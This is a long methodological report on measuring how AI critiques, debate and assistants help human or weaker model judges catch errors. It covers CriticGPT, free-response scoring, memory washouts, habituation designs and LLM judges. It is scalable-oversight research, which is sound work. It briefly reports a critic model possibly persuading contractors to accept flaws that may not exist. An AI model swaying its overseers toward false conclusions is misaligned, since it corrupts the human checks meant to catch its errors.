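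In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked paid contractors to list every flaw they could find in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries came from an AI model, some from a contractor doing an honest job, and some from a contractor who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Six contractors who had not seen the text before worked on each question. For each kind of summary, one worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques by the same AI model. The assisted contractors could copy a critique into their list with a click, and they edited only 15% of those they used.

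Contractors listed about 50% more flaws with AI help. They criticized 78% of the AI's own summaries with help and 54% without it. But they might have been accepting whatever the AI suggested, so the researchers also measured how many hidden flaws reviewers found. The contractors who planted these flaws had described them in advance. Reviewers found 45% of them with help and 27% without.

Each of these two figures has a standard error of 5 points. If they are independent, the 95% interval for the 18-point gain runs from 4 to 32. Saunders and colleagues calculated many of their standard errors by resampling passages, which accounts for the choice of passages but not the choice of contractors. The interval may therefore be too narrow for a claim about reviewers in general.

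The contractors who had written the misleading summaries also judged whether each comment was valid. They accepted 71% of comments from assisted reviewers and 73% from unassisted ones, so the critiques hardly changed the share of invalid comments. But assisted reviewers wrote more comments overall, and the published figures imply that invalid comments rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

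### Critiques of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code written by ChatGPT. Their reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code. Assisted reviewers started from a critique by CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to find problems, and could delete, edit or add comments.

The researchers used two kinds of bugs. Contractors inserted some into code that ChatGPT had written and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The others were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a rater had already noticed during ordinary work. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

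Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the known bug, missed a serious problem, included a trivial complaint or invented a bug.

CriticGPT alone caught many more of the inserted bugs than unassisted reviewers did. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred critiques by reviewers assisted by CriticGPT to those by unassisted reviewers 60.4% of the time. The published 69% interval is 58.0% to 62.8%, and a 95% interval would be about 56% to 65%. The paper says only that the interval was computed with a nonparametric bootstrap. If the bootstrap resampled individual comparisons, the interval doesn't account for variation between reviewers or between programs.

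Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. Their critiques contained fewer made-up bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people alone. The people therefore helped mainly by removing bad comments.

In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem was correct, without running the code. Test suites supplied the right answer. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help significantly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used AI models as judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and found that a single critique provided most of the benefit of debate.

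### When help directs attention

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers write 72 reviews of 12 small programs containing 48 problems that the researchers had inserted. The developers started from scratch, from a review by ChatGPT, or from a supposedly automatic review in which the researchers had listed all 48.

The median developer found 50% of the inserted problems both without help and with ChatGPT's review, even though that review mentioned 42% of them on average. Developers who started from it focused on the lines it discussed and added few of the problems it had missed. When the review covered every inserted problem, the typical developer reported all of them, so unwillingness to accept good advice doesn't explain why ChatGPT's review failed to raise the median.

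The study is too small to rule out a real benefit. Its regression gives an odds ratio of 1.00 for ChatGPT's review, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 1.98. If half of unassisted reviewers find a problem, anywhere from 33% to 66% of reviewers with ChatGPT's review could find it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the regression has no term for individual reviewers and treats the problems in one review as independent.

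Two experiments from 2026 also found that people miss many of an AI's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct assessments. If those rates held when only 5% of assessments were wrong, about four in five objections would be mistaken.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models and unsafe plans for AI agents. One form of help offered up to three candidate answers with reasons. The other divided the task into parts and filled in those the AI was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three people:

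| | Alone | Candidate answers | Divided task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the first AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items the second AI got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

*The two forms of help used different AI models, so each has its own set of AI errors.*

With help, overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. However, the three conditions ran as separate studies, and the records do not show that the researchers assigned people to them at random. The confidence intervals come from resampling items but not people. This matters most for the unsafe plans, where only 11 people made the unassisted judgments on 640 items, about 175 judgments each, so a few unusually careful people could make working alone look better than it is.

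Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes they caught in time. In older data, one set of questions had about seven unassisted votes per question but only three assisted ones, and larger panels are usually more accurate. On another set, their software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because of formatting, but almost none from the divided-task condition. An analyst should therefore check the number of usable judgments per case in each condition before comparing the conditions.

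### Scoring each flaw: free-response methods

Participants in Shi and colleagues' study gave one answer per item. A single verdict leaves out too much when a program has several bugs. A reviewer who rejects a buggy program because of an imaginary problem gets full credit, and one who finds three bugs scores no higher than one who finds only the easiest.

Radiologists face the same difficulty when a scan may show several tumours. In a free-response study, the reader marks every suspicious spot and rates her confidence in each one. Thompson, Chakraborty and colleagues used this method in *Effect of reconstruction methods and x-ray tube current–time product on nodule detection* (2016), with 11 readers and 68 images of an artificial chest. Half of the images contained one to three artificial nodules. A mark counted as a hit if it fell within 20 pixels of a nodule, and as a false mark otherwise.

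They scored the readers with the JAFROC figure of merit (for jackknife alternative free-response ROC). It is the chance that a real flaw gets a higher rating than every mark on a clean case. To calculate it, the analyst compares each flaw with each clean case:

- The comparison scores 1 if the flaw's rating is higher than the highest rating on the clean case, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower.
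- A flaw the reviewer missed, or a clean case without marks, gets a rating of 0, below any actual mark.
- The scores are averaged within each flawed case and then across flawed cases, so that a case with many flaws counts no more than a case with one.

Suppose Ana, the invented code reviewer, examines five programs alone. In another condition, she has a critique that points out two bugs she would have missed but also invents one in program 5:

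| Program | Real bugs | Ana's ratings alone | Ana's ratings with the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80, missed | 80, 60 |
| 2 | 1 | Missed (false mark: 70) | 75 (false mark: 70) |
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | False mark: 50 | False mark: 50 |
| 5 | 0 | No marks | False mark: 65 |

Alone, the bugs that she rated 80 and 60 beat both clean programs and score 1. Each bug she missed loses to program 4 and ties with program 5, for an average of 0.25. Program 1 therefore scores (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625, and her figure of merit is:

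(0.625 + 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 0.625

With the critique, the two bugs rated 60 beat program 4 but lose to the invented bug in program 5, so each scores 0.5. The figure of merit is:

(0.75 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75

An ordinary AUC based on the highest rating in each program would reverse this result. When Ana works alone, her highest ratings for the buggy programs are 80, 70 and 60, all above those for the clean ones, so her AUC is 1. With the critique it falls to 0.83. Her false mark in program 2 counts in her favor, and the critique gets no credit for the bug found there.

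The Obuchowski-Rockette (OR) and Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) analyses then work as before, with each reviewer's JAFROC value in place of her AUC. The jackknife leaves out one whole program at a time, not one bug, because bugs in the same program are not independent cases. When Ana works alone, leaving out program 5 lowers her figure of merit to 0.5, so the program's pseudovalue is 5 × 0.625 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.125. When she has the critique, leaving it out raises the figure to 1 because of the invented bug, so the pseudovalue is 5 × 0.75 − 4 × 1 = −0.25.

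Thompson and colleagues used the OR method but treated the images as fixed, because they all came from one artificial chest. Their readers did better with higher X-ray doses (*p* < 0.001), but the study found no significant difference between two ways of constructing the images (*p* = 0.79).

JAFROC needs adjusting for critiques. A comment on the right line of code can still give the wrong explanation, so someone has to decide what counts as finding a bug, ideally without knowing which condition the comment came from. JAFROC also ignores false marks on flawed cases, such as Ana's in program 2, so researchers should also report the number of false comments per case.

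### When nobody knows all the flaws

JAFROC also requires cases that are known to be clean. Radiologists can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy or follow-up, and Thompson and colleagues knew where every nodule was because they had put it there. Inserting a bug into a program creates one known flaw but does not show that the rest of the program is sound. Two researchers and a professional developer checked Tufano and colleagues' programs before the experiment, yet unassisted reviewers reported 7.7 problems on average, when the average program contained only four inserted ones.

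Inserted flaws may also differ from natural ones in ways that favour people working with or without AI help. McAleese and colleagues' contractors tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss, which makes AI help look less useful. A person had already found each of the naturally occurring bugs, which makes unassisted people look better. Using both kinds and reporting them separately is better than relying on either alone.

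**Expert panels** can assess flaws that nobody planted. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts independently assessed 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science without knowing how the AI system had been set up. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a study by Tufano and colleagues, two developers who rated the severity of problems reached only 0.32. Even perfect agreement would not show that a panel had found every flaw.

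Lists of flaws made by people can be very incomplete. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews with human reviews of 179 code changes. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' comments, but about 40% of the additional problems it raised were meaningful. An experiment that used the human comments as its answer key would count even the meaningful ones as false alarms.

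The overlap between two reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds six flaws and another finds five, with three in common. The second reviewer found half of the first's flaws, so the five are probably about half of all the flaws in the program. That makes about ten in total, two of which neither reviewer found. This calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two reviewers who start from the same critique will overlap more, which makes the list look more complete than it is.

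**Later discovery** of flaws resembles following a patient over time. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that reviewers of scientific papers can catch some technical errors, but deeper ones may appear only under later scrutiny. Waiting can reveal flaws that every reviewer missed, but flaws are more likely to surface in widely used programs and widely read papers, so a program with no reported bugs may just have few users.

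### How an AI-made answer key favours AI help

Experts could use AI to build a more complete list of flaws, but this can create a benefit where none exists. Suppose a set of programs contains 100 flaws, and AI tends to notice half of them. AI help makes reviewers better at finding those and worse at finding the others:

| | 50 flaws AI tends to notice | 50 other flaws | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
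| Reviewers find alone | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Reviewers find with AI | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Experts with AI put on the list | 90% | 30% | 60% |

The AI help has no overall benefit, but the experts' list contains 45 flaws of the first kind and only 15 of the second. If reviewers are equally likely to find listed and unlisted flaws of the same kind, those working alone find 24 of the 60 listed flaws (40%) and those with AI find 30 (50%), so the AI seems to add 10 percentage points. If the researchers count every comment about an unlisted flaw as a false alarm, AI help also seems to reduce false alarms from 16 to 10.

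It can also be hard to tell whether an AI has revealed a real flaw or persuaded someone to see one that isn't there. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers that low only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found some real flaws, but its arguments may have swayed the contractors who confirmed them. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized.

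A fairer method is to pool the comments from both conditions, remove any sign of where they came from, and have experts check each one without further AI help. For code, a test that reproduces the bug is better than an opinion. Researchers can then compare the number of confirmed flaws per case even if they don't know how many remain. In the invented example, this would correctly give 40 flaws in each condition. Experts would still make mistakes, and a condition that produces more comments gives them more chances to accept a false one.

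### Time per case

Critiques can also save or cost time, which matters when people have many outputs to check. In an early experiment by Saunders and colleagues, contractors wrote more comments in about the same time:

| Help | Minutes per summary | Comments per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.74 |
| Four critiques | 5.8 | 1.06 |
| Eight critiques | 6.3 | 1.31 |

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviews averaged 42 minutes without help and 56 minutes with ChatGPT's review, although the difference was not statistically significant. Developers had to read and check the AI's comments, and the typical reviewer found no more of the inserted problems with this help. An unassisted reviewer given the same extra time might have found more. A fair comparison therefore either gives reviewers equal time in both conditions or reports both time and accuracy. Longer reviews are not necessarily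 more careful, and Shi and colleagues found that large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy.

Researchers can also analyze time with the OR method by replacing each reviewer's AUC in each condition with her average time. Taking the logarithm of each time first keeps a few very long reviews from dominating the average. Researchers also need to decide in advance which times to exclude. Saunders and colleagues dropped any over an hour as likely breaks or timer errors, and Tufano and colleagues excluded 13 of their 72. If help makes some reviews much longer, excluding the longest ones could hide the added time.

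Time also limits the size of the experiment. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. At that rate, the 2,072 readings in the seven-reader study planned from the aortic dissection data would take more than 1,700 hours. Programs with several known flaws would provide more information per hour, though each flaw would add less than it would in a separate program.

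## Judges who change as they use the assistant: memory, habit and the order of cases

When a single review can take 50 minutes, researchers want each judge to work both with and without the assistant, ideally on the same cases, so that her ability and the cases' difficulty cancel out of the comparison. But by the second session she may remember the cases, and she may have become better at using the assistant or stopped checking its output.

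### Waiting for readers to forget

Radiology researchers who show a reader the same scan twice usually leave a gap between the two readings, called a washout period, and hope she forgets the first. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, trace the standard advice to Metz, who co-developed the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) method. He recommended that half the readers start with one condition and half with the other, and that the gap be as long as possible.

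Researchers have followed this advice unevenly. Haygood and colleagues examined 68 experiments in which memory could have affected the results. Researchers reported a gap in 46 of them, typically about two weeks, but in 15 at least one condition came at the same point for every reader. The US FDA's guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), now recommends at least four weeks. Gaps still vary widely, from one week in *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* to two months in Mallett and colleagues' study of colon scans and over six months in *Bringing light to the reading room*.

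Radiologists can remember scans they have seen, but not well. Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016), in *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*, showed 12 radiologists 72 chest X-rays for three seconds each, then asked them to pick out the ones they had seen from a mixture of old and new. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 85% for photographs of everyday scenes. In a second experiment, with X-rays of bones and joints, 11 radiologists did no better than chance after an average gap of seven weeks.

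*Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task, in which 33 radiologists wrote structured reports on ten chest X-rays. When they returned, typically a day and a half later, they said they remembered 50% of the patients they had seen before and 20% of those they hadn't. The radiologists saw new X-rays of the earlier patients, so they might recognize identical images more often.

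These experiments measured whether radiologists recognized an image, but recognition matters only if it changes their diagnosis. *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations* (2011) found that memory affected readers' performance after a short washout, mainly when their confidence was low. Those are also the cases where assistance could help most. A washout of seven weeks is therefore better supported than one of four, although radiologists who study a scan for several minutes may remember it longer than those who saw it for three seconds.

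### Why a debate is harder to forget

A radiologist who recognizes a chest X-ray still doesn't know whether her first diagnosis was right, but a judge who has read a debate may remember the quotation that settled the question and no longer need the debate. The washout experiments tested memory for pictures, so they offer little guidance on how long people remember an argument. However, Evans and colleagues found that distinctive images were easier to remember, and a question about a particular story is more distinctive than another chest X-ray.

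Swapping the order for half the judges cancels a memory effect only if the effect is equally large in both orders. Suppose judges score 55% alone and 75% with a debate. Those who start alone score 55% and then 75%. Those who start with the debate score 75%, and if they remember it, they score 75% again when they later answer the same questions alone. The average is then 75% with the debate and 65% without, so the measured gain is 10 points when the true gain is 20.

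The researchers could discard the second session, but then they would need many more judges. They could take each judge's answer immediately before and after the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, but a second look at the case may improve the answer even without the debate. They could also have every judge work in every condition, with different cases in each.

### Never showing a judge the same case twice

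Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, used this design to test ClinGeX, an AI agent that helps specialists interpret genetic findings. They ran it separately for three kinds of task, each with 45 cases and 15 readers. Every reader judged nine cases: three alone, three with the general-purpose chatbot DeepSeek and three with ClinGeX. Three different readers judged each case, one in each condition, so all three conditions covered the same 45 cases and no reader could remember a case from another condition.

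| Task | Alone | With DeepSeek | With ClinGeX | *p*, ClinGeX vs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying genetic variants | 22.2% | 15.6% | 51.1% | 0.013 |
| Explaining rare diseases | 28.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 0.017 |
| Choosing the next step in cancer care | 31.1% | 20.0% | 64.4% | 0.002 |

*Share of conclusions that an expert panel judged substantially correct.*

The gains are large and similar across the three tasks, which makes a real benefit likely. The *p*-values come from a mixed model that allows readers to differ in ability and cases to differ in difficulty, but assumes that ClinGeX helps every reader equally on the log-odds scale. With three verdicts per reader in each condition, this assumption probably makes little difference. The model also treats the 45 rare-disease cases as independent, although the researchers built them from only 25 patients.

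The order of conditions may also matter. The paper describes three sequences: alone, DeepSeek, ClinGeX; DeepSeek, ClinGeX, alone; and ClinGeX, alone, DeepSeek. It also says that the researchers randomized the order. If readers worked in these three orders, two-thirds of them did their unassisted cases straight after using ClinGeX. Anything they had learned from it would improve their unassisted results, while any dependence on it would worsen them. Using all six possible orders would balance these effects.

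A more basic limit is that the design can't show whether the assistant helps on some cases and harms on others. With one verdict per case and condition, the data give only the sum of the noise ε and (τC)ᵢₖ, which is how well the condition suits the case.

Suppose readers are equally able and an experiment gives these results:

| Verdict alone | Verdict with AI | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 48% |
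| Wrong | Wrong | 32% |
| Right | Right | 12% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% |

Two explanations fit the data perfectly. Every case may be alike, with any reader having a 20% chance of getting it right alone and a 60% chance with the AI. The four shares are then products of those chances (for example, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48). Or chance may play no part, and the AI may mislead every reader on the same 8% of cases, which a developer would urgently want to find.

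A second reader for each case in each condition would distinguish the two explanations. Two assisted readers would agree on 52% of cases under the first explanation and on all of them under the second. Khan and colleagues had about five verdicts per question under each protocol, enough to look for such differences. An experimenter who can't collect repeat readings for every case could collect them for a subset.

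The usual Obuchowski-Rockette (OR) analysis doesn't suit the genomics design either. No two readers shared a case within a condition, so Cov2 can't be estimated.

### What repeated use does to a judge

Using new cases prevents judges from relying on their memory of old ones, but judges can still change as they work. In *Learning effects in visual grading assessment of model-based reconstruction algorithms*, radiologists came to dislike one type of processed CT image more as they reviewed more scans. A judge who uses an assistant may learn when to trust it, start accepting all its answers, or get tired of its mistakes and ignore it.

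Few experiments check whether an algorithm's effect changes as people use it or persists after it is removed. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials published since 2023 in which some people used an algorithm more than once, and only 51 (19%) examined either question. The exact share is uncertain because an AI tool classified the trials first and a single person checked its work, correcting 36 of the trials on this point.

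Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which compares how well people would do on a given case with different histories:

- The **global effect** compares someone who has had assistance on every case so far, including this one, with someone who has never had it.
- The **immediate effect** compares someone who gets assistance for the first time on this case with someone who has never had it.
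- The **habituation effect** compares someone who has had assistance all along with someone who gets it for the first time on this case.
- The **skilling effect** compares someone who loses assistance on this case, after having it on all the earlier ones, with someone who has never had it.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this invented example, an assistant helps at first but judges gradually stop checking its answers:

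| | Case 1 | Case 11 | Case 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Assisted for the first time | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Assisted on every case so far | 78% | 72% | 66% |
| Assisted until now, then alone | – | 67% | 64% |
| **Immediate effect** | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| **Habituation effect** | 0 | −6 | −12 |
| **Global effect** | +8 | +2 | −4 |
| **Skilling effect** | – | −3 | −6 |

*Effects are in percentage points.*

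If accuracy falls steadily, the average gain would be 5 points in an experiment with ten cases per judge and 2 points in one with 21. Neither average would show that by case 21 the judges would do better without the assistant, or that they have become worse at working alone.

The opposite pattern, in which assistance harms at first and helps later, suggests that judges need practice before their verdicts count. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people when a benefit fades, to find out whether they rely on the algorithm too much or ignore it. Oversight researchers can also compare judges' accuracy on cases the AI gets right with their accuracy on cases it gets wrong. Growing overreliance lowers accuracy mainly where the AI is wrong, while growing neglect lowers it mainly where the AI is right.

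### Why tossing a coin for each case gives a biased answer

In 52 of the 274 trials, researchers randomized assistance separately for each decision, which lets every judge work in both conditions on comparable cases. But if half the cases come with assistance, judges get only half as much experience with the assistant as people who use it all the time. The experiment therefore measures the effect of occasional help, which may be a poor guide to the effect of regular use.

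Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for three simple models of behaviour. In the formulas below, *p* is the share of cases with assistance, *a* is the share of cases on which the AI is right, and *b* is the strength of the change. The example uses *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.2.

| Behaviour | What changes with use | Long-run error in the estimated effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
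| Automation bias | Judges agree with the AI more, right or wrong | −(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)*b* | 5 points too low |
| Alert fatigue | Judges agree less after seeing the AI make mistakes | +(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)(1 − *a*)*b* | 1.25 points too high |
| Calibrated reliance | Judges agree more when the AI is right and less when it is wrong | −(1 − *p*)*b* | 10 points too low |

In an example of automation bias, judges who always have the AI end up agreeing with it 20 percentage points more often than they did at first, while judges who have it half the time end up agreeing only 10 points more often. The 10 points of agreement they did not gain would have been correct 75% of the time and wrong 25%, so they would have raised accuracy by 10 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5 points.

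Growing automation bias makes people more accurate here because the model assumes that judges are equally likely to agree with the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. In reality, the effect of deferring more depends on whether the judge or the AI is more often right when they disagree. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, judges who overruled the AI were usually wrong, so more deference would have helped them. If the AI had been wrong half the time, judges who overruled it would probably have been right more often than not, and more deference would have hurt. Randomly assigning assistance case by case would then make the AI look better than it would be in constant use.

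The genomics study has a similar limit. Each reader used ClinGeX on only three cases, so the results provide little evidence about someone who uses it every day.

### The stepped double wedge

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design. Some people always have assistance and some never do. The rest either start without it and gain it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. With four periods, there are eight groups:

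| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Start in 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start in 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start in 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stop in 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stop in 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop in 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

In period 3, the "Always" and "Stop in 4" groups have had assistance throughout, and the "Never" and "Start in 4" groups have never had it. The difference between these two pairs of groups is the global effect. Comparing "Start in 3" with the pair that never had assistance gives the immediate effect, and comparing it with the pair that always had assistance gives the habituation effect. The skilling effect is the difference between "Stop in 3" and the pair that never had assistance.

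The drawback is that each comparison uses only some of the judges. With 80 judges in eight equal groups, only the 20 in "Always" and "Never" contribute to the estimate of the global effect in period 4. If 40 judges had assistance throughout and 40 had none, all 80 would contribute and the standard error would be half as large.

Wang and Baiocchi also simulated when the double wedge estimates the average global effect more accurately than tossing a coin for each case, taking both bias and random error into account. This table gives the approximate number of people it needs:

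| Strength of change (*b*) | Automation bias | Alert fatigue | Calibrated reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,678 | More than they simulated | 1,247 |
| 0.1 | 833 | More than they simulated | 260 |
| 0.2 | 175 | 5,827 | Fewer than they simulated |

The median trial in their review had 89 people. For an experiment of that size, the double wedge is usually a poor way to estimate the average effect unless judges change a lot. But assigning each case by coin toss can't separate the four effects without assumptions about how behaviour changes.

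If researchers need the four effects only for the last period, they can keep just the "Always", "Never", "Start in 4" and "Stop in 4" groups. With 80 judges, each comparison would then use 40. Each period can contain a block of cases. Each judge should see the cases in a different random order, because otherwise a few hard cases in the last block could be mistaken for a change in the judges.

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same and recommends a single decision. A chatbot that adapts to its user breaks both assumptions, and the experiment then measures how the judge and the assistant change together. Wang and Baiocchi's basic definitions also cover only the people and cases in the experiment, so anyone making a broader claim still has to treat those people and cases as samples.

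### Adding time to the DBM and OR models

DBM and OR assume that each judge has one true level of performance per condition. If her performance changes as she works, both methods estimate its average over the cases she judged. The confidence interval reflects how much the estimate would vary with different judges and cases, but not with a longer or shorter session. In the invented example, both methods would estimate a gain of 2 points, even though the true effect went from +8 to −4.

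Change over time can also distort the variances. If every judge sees the cases in the same order, a fading benefit looks like case-by-condition variance, because the assistant seems to help more on the early cases. In a crossover study, practice can look like judge-by-condition variance. Suppose judges do 3 points better in their second session, whichever condition it is. The measured gain from assistance is then 3 points too high for judges who have it second and 3 points too low for those who have it first. The average gain is still correct, but if the true gains have a standard deviation of 4 points, the measured gains have one of 5. Including the session in the model removes this extra spread.

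For single verdicts, a simple way to include time is:

*X* = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + Cₖ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + (τC)ᵢₖ + α*t* + β*h* (if assisted) + γ*h* (if unassisted) + ε

Here *t* is the case's position in the judge's sequence and *h* is the number of earlier cases she judged with assistance. The coefficient α is the effect of general practice or fatigue, β is the habituation effect per assisted case, and γ is the skilling effect per assisted case. In the invented example, α = 0, β = −0.6 points and γ = −0.3 points. At case 21, a judge who has always had assistance has *h* = 20, so her habituation effect is 20 × −0.6 = −12 points.

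This model assumes that behaviour changes at a constant rate, so it would fit badly if judges became less careful over the first five cases and then stayed the same. It also requires judges to start using the assistant at different times. If each judge has the assistant for either every case or none, *h* equals *t* − 1 for every assisted judge, and the model can't separate habituation from a change in how useful the assistant is to a first-time user.

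Calculating an AUC takes many cases, so the analyst can't calculate one for each position in the case order. The analyst can instead calculate each judge's AUC separately for the first and second half of her cases in each condition, then test whether the gain changes between the halves. Because each half contains only half the cases, noise from cases and individual readings makes the standard error of this change about twice that of the average gain. Detecting a change of 0.05 in the gain would therefore take at least four times as many cases as detecting an average gain of 0.05 with the same judges.

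## Language models as stand-ins for human judges

Tracking how judges change takes many verdicts from each, and human judges are slow and expensive. Many debate experiments therefore use language models as judges, usually weaker than the debaters. A model can judge thousands of cases overnight and retains no memory between separate runs. But it is hard to decide which other judges, if any, its results apply to.

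### Four models in place of people

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as "stand-ins for human judges" to save money and time. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They answered 128 questions from each of nine sets, covering reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and images.

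Judges did better with debate than with a consultant who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Whether they also did better with debate than when answering alone depended on the judge. On text questions with no hidden article, debate made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate and GPT-3.5 more accurate (*p* = 0.037), and it made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (*p* = 0.1).

This is judge-by-condition variance, and here it is large enough to reverse the result. Kenton and colleagues discount two of the four judges, Gemma because it was too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was no weaker than the debaters. Discounting them is reasonable, but it leaves only two judges. The error bars are calculated separately for each judge and assume that questions are independent, so they account for variation across similar questions but not across judges.

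The paper also gives a reason to expect models to differ from people. Developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them. In 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged, 11 of the mistakes came from its own faulty logic, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

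Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One model wrote an answer and defended it. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct.

They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct answers and another for identifying wrong ones. A judge that accepts every answer scores at most 50 out of 100, however many are correct.

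| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | 95% interval | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 82% → 31% |
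| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 | 67% → 53% |

*The last column covers a reviewed sample of correct verdicts.*

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judges did less checking of their own once they had a critique to read. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a program that failed when its input was zero. The critic pointed this out, but the judge rejected the objection, citing a special case that did not exist in the code.

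The rule about the critic's advantage is not very surprising, because a judge that in effect adopts the critic's verdicts will gain about as much as the critic's lead over it. In the three successful pairs, judges that saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic, which is consistent with this. The rule is still a useful check before an experiment, since a critic that is no better than the judge has little to offer. But critic quality and checking both failed in the other two pairs, so five pairs cannot show how much each matters.

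The gain also depended heavily on the judge and its instructions. When the researchers gave the same Qwen transcripts to a larger judge, the gain fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With the original judge and simpler instructions, it fell to 7.3 points. Both drops occurred mainly because the judge did much better in consultancy.

### Which population do the models come from?

Elasky and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling problems, which treats each pair of models as fixed. Treating the five pairs as a sample instead gives an average gain of 9.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 18.5. But it is hard to say what that interval describes, because the researchers did not draw the pairs at random from a list of models, and the pairs differ in their debaters and tasks as well as their judges.

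A radiologist in a study can represent other radiologists with similar training, but it is much less clear what population a language model represents. The population could be every model on sale this month or every model a laboratory might use next year, and each set of instructions could count as a separate judge. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends treating models as random only when the conclusion is meant to cover capable models in general. Even with a clear population, a handful of models gives a very imprecise estimate of how much its members vary. In Kishore's simulated example with three models, the estimated variance in how strictly models score is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

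Models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The design effect from the start of this report then gives the number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

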